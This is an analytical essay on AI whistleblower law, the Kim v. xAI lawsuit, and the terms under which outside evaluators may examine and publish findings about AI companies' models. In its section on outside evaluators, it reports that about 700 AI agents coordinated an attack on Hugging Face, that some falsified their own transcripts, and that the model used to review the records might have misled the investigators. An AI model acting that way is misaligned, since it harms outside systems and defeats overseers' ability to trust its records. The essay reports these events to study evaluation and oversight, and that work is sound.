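On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential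 information about risks after other channels have failed. They agreed that trade secrets deserve protection and that staff should first use an internal channel if an adequate one exists.

### What the companies publish about reporting channels

OpenAI later published its Raising Concerns Policy. Employees can report a problem to a manager, to legal or personnel staff, or anonymously to a hotline, and they remain free to go to a government agency. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full.

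Other companies had published parts of their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, it promised that such clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses exist. It also promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. xAI wrote in its August 2025 risk framework that employees are protected if they warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. Google and Meta have codes of conduct with helplines for reporting any kind of misconduct.

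Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and brief its officers and directors every quarter. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a company to publish how many concerns its staff raised or how many led to changes, although those numbers would reveal no technical secrets.

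A good written policy also doesn't prevent disputes about why somebody lost a job. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues probably can't tell who is right, and they have to decide whether to speak up themselves.

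### Kim v. xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. He had joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and the company promoted him that December. According to *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, he then began to object that xAI devoted too little to safety.

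Kim says he warned in January 2025 that the Grok chatbot could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed stricter tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. He says his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, answered such warnings by calling AI safety "useless", and had earlier said AI would "kill us all anyway".

Kim also studied Grok's political bias and how it treated different racial groups. On 8 July 2025, during this work, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI blamed faulty code, but Kim blames clumsy instructions the company had written to correct what it saw as a bias in the model. In August he sent xAI's legal department a report that found Grok systematically discriminated against certain racial groups.

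Kim gave Elon Musk a progress update on Friday 12 September and planned a demonstration for the following week. Ba dismissed him on Monday evening, saying that the safety project was "not working out". Kim called Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected. Kim says Hendrycks told him later that night that Ba kept changing the reason for the dismissal. Kim also accuses xAI of dismissing him partly to stop his equity from vesting.

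xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appears in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Ba had left xAI in February 2026, according to Financial Express. No answer to the complaint, ruling or settlement appears to have become public by early December, so nobody has tested Kim's allegations in court.

The timing is good evidence for Kim, and Hendrycks could be an important witness. But Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president about a week before Kim sued, so xAI's lawyers will probably question Hendrycks's neutrality. Kim's portrayal of Musk is also a little awkward, because Kim says that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba defied him, yet Musk didn't reply when Kim asked him for his job back that night.

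Kim alleges that around August 2025 Ba misrepresented aspects of a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid testing that EU rules required, and that Musk had to intervene. Financial Express describes this as misrepresenting "metrics", but Kim's complaint includes no figures and doesn't identify the rule or whom Ba allegedly misled. The date is at least plausible, because the AI Act's duties for such models had just begun. Because of the lawsuit, the AI Office knows which records to request from xAI.

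### A dangerous test result that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests her company's unreleased model, as her job requires, and finds that it can talk a beginner through making a poison that could kill about 20 people. The company is a large frontier developer that has followed its published safety framework and made no false claims about the model. No American statute forbids it to release the model. She tells her manager, who does nothing, and considers going to the authorities.

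| Law | Whom it covers | Whom they may tell | Does it cover her result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Government agencies; superiors; colleagues who can investigate | No, unless she reasonably believes that it reveals a violation |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The attorney general; federal authorities; superiors; covered colleagues who can investigate | No, because 20 deaths are too few |
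| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual, including contractors | American officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | No, because she suspects no violation |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Internal channels; authorities; sometimes the public | Possibly, if she works in the EU |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | AI companies' current and former employees and contractors | Superiors; federal authorities; Congress | Probably, if it becomes law |

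*Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a page by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, lists threats to public health or safety among the things that section 1102.5 covers. The statute itself is narrower, because it requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation.

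Kim's lawyers therefore had to connect his warnings to particular laws. They cite a federal ban on explaining how to make weapons to someone known to be planning a violent crime, although xAI would rarely know what a Grok user planned. They also cite a passage in California's Government Code against discrimination by AI systems, which reads more like a statement of principle than a rule a company can break. Their consumer protection argument looks stronger. If xAI told customers that Grok was safe and unbiased, and Kim's report showed otherwise, he had reason to think the company was misleading them. The EU episode does not help him, because section 1102.5 covers only American law.

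Like Gruendel in his case against Figure AI, Kim needs only a reasonable belief that there was a violation, not proof of one, and he can use the same 90-day presumption of retaliation. The engineer in the example has a harder case because she believes the model is dangerous but legal. If the company had advertised that the model could not give such instructions, the same test result would suggest that the company was deceiving customers, and section 1102.5 would probably cover her.

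The engineer's job qualifies her for protection under SB 53, but her result falls short of the law's definition of catastrophic risk. If the poison could kill 200 people in one incident, SB 53 would protect her for telling her manager or the attorney general. It still wouldn't protect a colleague who designs the app's menus and happens to see the same result. The law also covers reports that a company has violated it, for example by ignoring the company's own safety framework, and it forbids companies to use contracts to prevent the reports it covers.

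Section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect the engineer against retaliation, such as losing her job, but the company could still sue her for disclosing a trade secret if she hands over the test report. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from such claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She suspects no violation, so she doesn't qualify. Someone in Kim's position probably would, but not if he sent the documents to the EU's AI Office, because the immunity doesn't extend to disclosures to foreign officials. The company might also sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, though American courts often refuse to enforce such agreements against people who report lawbreaking to the authorities.

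If the engineer worked in Paris, her result might reveal a violation, because a company that ignored it could be breaking its duty under the AI Act to reduce systemic risks. The EU Whistleblower Directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. The AI Office has had an encrypted reporting tool since November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco can use it too, but European law is unlikely to protect her from dismissal.

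Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest federal proposal because it covers a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. They point out that a federal law for government employees has used this standard for decades without courts requiring a catastrophe. Twenty deaths would surely meet it. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as covering a company's failure to respond appropriately to such a danger. The engineer's case would be stronger because her manager did nothing. If he had delayed the release to fix the problem, the company could say it had responded. New York already protects private employees who report dangers of this kind, so she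 might be covered today if she worked in the company's New York office.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It has supporters in both parties, so someone could easily reintroduce it.

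Congress could also weaken the protection that employees have now. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a sponsor of a separate package of AI bills says the package would replace SB 53, California's frontier safety law, with federal rules. Employees might then lose the law's whistleblower protection unless Congress enacted its own.

### Telling a journalist

None of the American laws in the table protects the engineer if she gives her test result to a journalist, and the federal bill wouldn't either. The company could dismiss and sue her, even if the result revealed a clear violation of the law. The journalist could usually publish the result legally.

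The EU directive protects people who go public if they have reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases. It also protects people who go straight to the press if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent or obvious danger, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the problem. If they qualify for this protection and had good reason to think that disclosing a trade secret was necessary to reveal the violation, the company can't hold them liable for the disclosure.

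It is reasonable to treat disclosure to an authority differently from disclosure to the press. An authority can check a claim before acting on it and keep the technical details secret, while a newspaper's readers include competitors and perhaps people who want to make the poison. But officials don't always act without public pressure. The leak of Meta's chatbot rules helped to prompt the FTC's study, and if the source was an American employee, the law probably gave them little protection. The European approach seems better, because it gives officials the first chance to act and lets employees go to the press if officials fail to.

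### The employers' case

AI companies have reason to worry about what their staff take with them. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers and of economic espionage to benefit China. xAI sued a former engineer in 2025, accusing him of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI.

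xAI also sued OpenAI itself. A judge dismissed that case in June 2026, according to Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025), because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. Companies can use this as an argument for strict confidentiality agreements. If a secret reaches a rival and the courts offer no remedy against the rival, the company has to rely on its contract with the employee.

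A company can forbid staff to take its secrets to a competitor without forbidding them to criticise the company or speak to an official. OpenAI's exit agreement did much more than protect trade secrets, because a former employee could break it by expressing an opinion based entirely on public information.

OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 is harder to classify. The company accused him of leaking information. He said he had shared a document about safety with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also believed that his memo to the board about weak security had contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denied. A company can't let each employee decide what is sensitive, but it can name outside experts whom staff may consult in confidence.

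Insiders can also be wrong. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the press that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient and published some of his conversations with it. Google said its experts had reviewed his claims and found them baseless, and it dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. Most outside researchers also thought he was mistaken. A false alarm like this can hurt a company and frighten people, which is another reason to encourage employees to go to an authority before the press.

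The laws in the table require a reasonable belief or a genuine suspicion, so they can protect an employee who makes an honest mistake but not one who invents a danger. A lower standard would be unfair to employers, and a higher one, such as proof, would exclude most honest employees because one engineer seldom sees all the evidence. She may have seen an alarming test without knowing that another team had fixed the problem. An official who receives her report can ask the company for the other team's results, which a journalist has no power to demand.

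## Outside evaluators: who decides what they may publish

An AI company can also choose to show its records to outsiders. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine what its agents had done. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study the dangers of advanced AI. The researchers read logs that no journalist or customer had seen. But OpenAI agreed on the questions with them beforehand, decided which data they received and could remove any non-public information from their report.

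### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes these terms in detail. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. They pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August.

On the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it searched for any agent that had used the message board where the agents planned the attack, and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates. Until then, the researchers had thought "PHASEONE", which kept appearing on the board, was a stage of a project. It was the name of an agent that had sent the others hundreds of assignments.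 If the researchers had published after two days, they might have missed one of the main organisers.

The seven agreed questions concerned what the agents did, how they worked together and what reasons they gave. The scope excluded how the agents had learned to behave this way, OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of the company's own investigation. The outside researchers could not query the research model mainly responsible, and OpenAI said it had also blocked its own staff from accessing that model. They could not search the company's systems, but they could ask for more data, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

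METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read in six days, so they had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers say they can't rule out that it misled them.

OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the researchers could publish the scope and general terms of their work. It removed some details of how the research model was trained and used, a few figures and part of an agent's name. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The researchers' private report to OpenAI had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

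After OpenAI commented, the researchers made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stand by their substantive claims. But they admit in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. These concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it.

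Nobody outside can compare the drafts, so readers can't tell how much the changes of emphasis softened the report. It is still unflattering, since it includes the findings that about 700 agents joined the attack and that some worked out how to falsify their own transcripts. The researchers also deserve credit for the footnote, which they could have left out. Other evaluators may feel the same pressure and not mention it, which would be more worrying.

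OpenAI's power to redact was not unusual. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

### Promises and negotiations

On 12 September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI, which said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

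Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies were privately asking for considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, the companies still wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to one of Reuters' sources. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

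Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may say whether it has made major redactions.

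These answers don't flatly contradict Reuters, because a company that drops a demand in early October can truthfully say a week later that it makes no such demand. The anonymous sources may also have had a stake in the negotiations. But OpenAI's distinction between approving a text and redacting it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the company initially decides what is confidential. Another person who knew about past dealings told Reuters that evaluators sometimes need the information companies most want to protect to judge a model's risk.

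The companies' main fear was that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One safeguard under discussion was to stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is a reasonable precaution, though it would make evaluators, who are already scarce, less available. Another was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. This would do more harm, because an engineer is unlikely to speak frankly about a failed safety test while a colleague is watching.

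In early October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

The evaluators had published their own terms on 18 September, in an open letter. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had more than 100 signatories at first, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and more than 200 by mid-October. It sets out five conditions:

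1. Evaluators are independent of the company and keep full editorial control. The company doesn't own them, do other significant business with them or pay them according to what they find.
2. The company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence and speak directly to the board. The company may redact only for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
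4. The company can't punish unflattering findings, for example by suing the evaluators, and their funding is secure enough to survive such findings.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

### The terms in force by December

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The agreement with Apollo Research has the fullest published terms. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then tell readers how the redactions affect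 its conclusions.

Apollo has less freedom to use what employees tell it. It can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi, which quotes the terms at length. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

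Under another agreement, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. METR will set its own priorities within that run, though OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will publish some findings but write mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

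This is real access, and no law forced OpenAI to give it, but it isn't what Altman promised. The projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce's restriction is especially unfortunate because the past summer's most serious incidents involved an unreleased model.

Around the same time, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and what he said were dozens of other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If that case reaches discovery, the state may obtain records that OpenAI left out of the evaluators' scope.

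Anthropic has published less about its terms. It announced on 18 September that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access comparable to an employee's and says many details are still undecided. No fuller terms appear to have become public by early December. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, it may have kept the right to approve Faculty's reports.

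Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the safety evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. If much of that work involves Anthropic's models, the partnership would probably fail the open letter's first condition.

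### What each kind of access can establish

The right to publish is of little use to an evaluator who has not seen enough to reach a conclusion. Access comes in roughly four kinds, and a company can grant one without the others.

| Access | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | How the model answers particular questions | What it did last month, or whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test |
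| Inspecting its internals | Signs of lying or tampering that the answers don't reveal | What the company knew, or whether an unfamiliar kind of lie would show up |
| Reading records | What agents did, what tests found and when staff noticed | Anything the company didn't record or didn't hand over |
| Interviewing staff | What the records mean, who made a decision and what else to ask for | Anything staff don't know or are afraid to say |

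A model's internals are the numbers that pass through the layers of its network while it produces an answer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much access to these internals helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how many layers each one had access to, how many queries it could make and its size.

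The results depended on the task. When the task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people, asking more questions and using a larger auditor helped more than looking inside it. When the task was to detect lies by four large language models, only the first layer of internal access made a difference, though asking more questions also helped modestly. More access sometimes did not help with kinds of lie the auditor had not seen in training.

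In the remaining task, a dishonest developer passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to the model's internals was decisive, and the layers closest to the input were the most useful, presumably because they still closely reflect the input the model actually received.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that companies and evaluators could use such results to bargain. A company that won't reveal a model's internals might instead offer 10,000 extra queries, if these would let the evaluator reach an equally accurate answer. This could settle some disputes about ordinary tests. It would help little where an evaluator suspects the company of tampering with the evidence, because in the experiment extra queries were a poor substitute for internal access. The experiments on bias and tampering used very small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to a model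 like GPT-5.6 Sol.

Unusually, METR's researchers had many records and several interviews but no access to the main model. They could reconstruct what the agents did over several days, but they could not rerun the same model in the same situation with different instructions to see whether it attacked again. METR wants future investigators to be able to search a company's training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder. Ideally, they could also have part of the data removed to see how that changes a model's behaviour. A company could fairly object to the cost of retraining its largest model, though retraining a smaller version might be informative enough.

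Even complete access to a developer may not be enough, because much of the evidence about harm comes from the organisations that use its products. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data from its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for the data, the agency could not supply it completely or on time.

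### Why neither side trusts the other

A company risks helping its competitors when it gives an outside evaluator access. Someone who spends four months reading training records could save a competitor a great deal of money by sharing what they learned, even without copying any files. Even ordinary queries can help an outsider imitate a model. Few people are qualified to do this work, so an evaluator's next client or employer may well be a rival.

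The evaluator may also have existing ties to a rival. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

Evaluators fear that the companies that grant them access will shape their findings. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and signed the open letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A company can shape findings without threatening anyone, and METR's footnote describes how this happens even when the company is helpful.

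Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, thinks the evaluators are already too close to the industry. He describes a small group of organisations that share staff and donors, some with links to AI companies. One signatory of the letter, Page Hedley of Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

The evaluators have a written standard of independence, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that no such standard can remove the lure of being invited back. The connections he lists don't show that anyone has changed a finding to please a company, but they are a reason not to rely on evaluators' good intentions alone.

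A company may fear that an evaluator will take its secrets to a job at another AI company, while readers of a report may wonder whether the evaluator hopes to work for the company being evaluated. A cooling-off period before an evaluator may join any AI company would help with both concerns. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

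### Comparing the remedies

The open letter would limit the reasons for redaction, so a company could not remove a passage just because it is embarrassing. But intellectual property is a permitted reason, and most serious disputes are likely to be about that. Apollo's right to describe the effect of redactions is easier to enforce because Apollo can exercise it alone. Readers then know that some evidence is missing and how much it matters, though not what it is.

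Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators focus on verifying or disproving a developer's own safety claims. A clear claim, such as "no model has tried to evade its monitoring during internal use", makes it easier to identify the records an evaluator needs. But a company could avoid making claims about its weakest areas, so evaluators also need to be able to add claims of their own.

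Kalkar and colleagues propose leaving final decisions to third parties. A public body or other overseer would license evaluators and confirm that their requests for information are proportionate. A company that objects to a request would have to suggest an alternative. If the company and the evaluator still disagreed, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. A panel of other evaluators would review disputed findings. "Insufficient evidence" would be a legitimate result, so a company could not get a good report by withholding records.

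Chowdhury co-wrote the plan, and her company could benefit from laws that increase demand for evaluators. Still, the plan deals with the main problem better than a negotiated contract does, because neither the company nor the evaluator makes the final decision. It is weaker on publication. The overseer would receive the full report, and a regulator or court would see it if the company had to fix something, but the public would get only a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. That is much less than METR and Redwood published about the Hugging Face attack. It would be better to let evaluators publish in full by default and have the arbitrator rule on each proposed redaction.

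An evaluator that depends on one company's fees also has a financial reason not to offend it. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funds should pay for this work in the long run. In the meantime, it is discussing an arrangement in which METR would use its own money.

Only a legal duty to admit evaluators would remove the fear in METR's footnote. Arbitration and pooled funding wouldn't remove it if companies could still decide whether to invite anyone. Illinois's audit law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developer, but doesn't specify who approves them, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Under a law California passed in September 2026, the state will license evaluators, but no company has to hire one. The federal FRONTIER bill would combine the two approaches by requiring an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed by the Commerce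 Department.

### The White House Accord

The federal government's main contribution so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September. One of its four safety measures is for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord doesn't specify what the auditor may see or publish, or who pays. It is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

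A company could satisfy wording like this with a very modest review. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord. thezvi notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's much stronger promise of employee-level access, and suspects the company is backing away from that promise. Regulators can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken one as vague as the Accord's.

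### The government's unpublished framework

The government also reviews some advanced models before their release, under a voluntary framework completed on 1 August. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) complains that the administration has described the framework only in general terms. Allen writes for Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and also asked which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on. On 1 September, the group sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices to enforce the request, and asked for a preliminary injunction.

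Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right also wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Officials had shown it to selected technology companies in August but had mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. Large companies therefore knew what the government would look for, while some of their competitors did not.

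Here the government, rather than a company, is keeping the secret, and the justifications are different. The exemption for commercial secrets hardly applies, because officials wrote the framework themselves. The exemption for internal deliberations doesn't normally cover a policy that an agency has adopted. The government has a better case for withholding particular tests, because hackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to pass them. It could also classify some passages on national security grounds, but it could remove those and still publish the procedure, the standards for approval and the legal basis.

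The two kinds of secrecy can reinforce each other. A company might tell the public that the government has reviewed its model, while the government refuses to explain what the review involved. An outside evaluator with the company's permission to publish a finding could still need the government's, much as Anthropic reportedly needed American approval before showing Mythos to the EU. Protect Democracy points out that, without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials delay a model because it is dangerous or because they dislike its developer.
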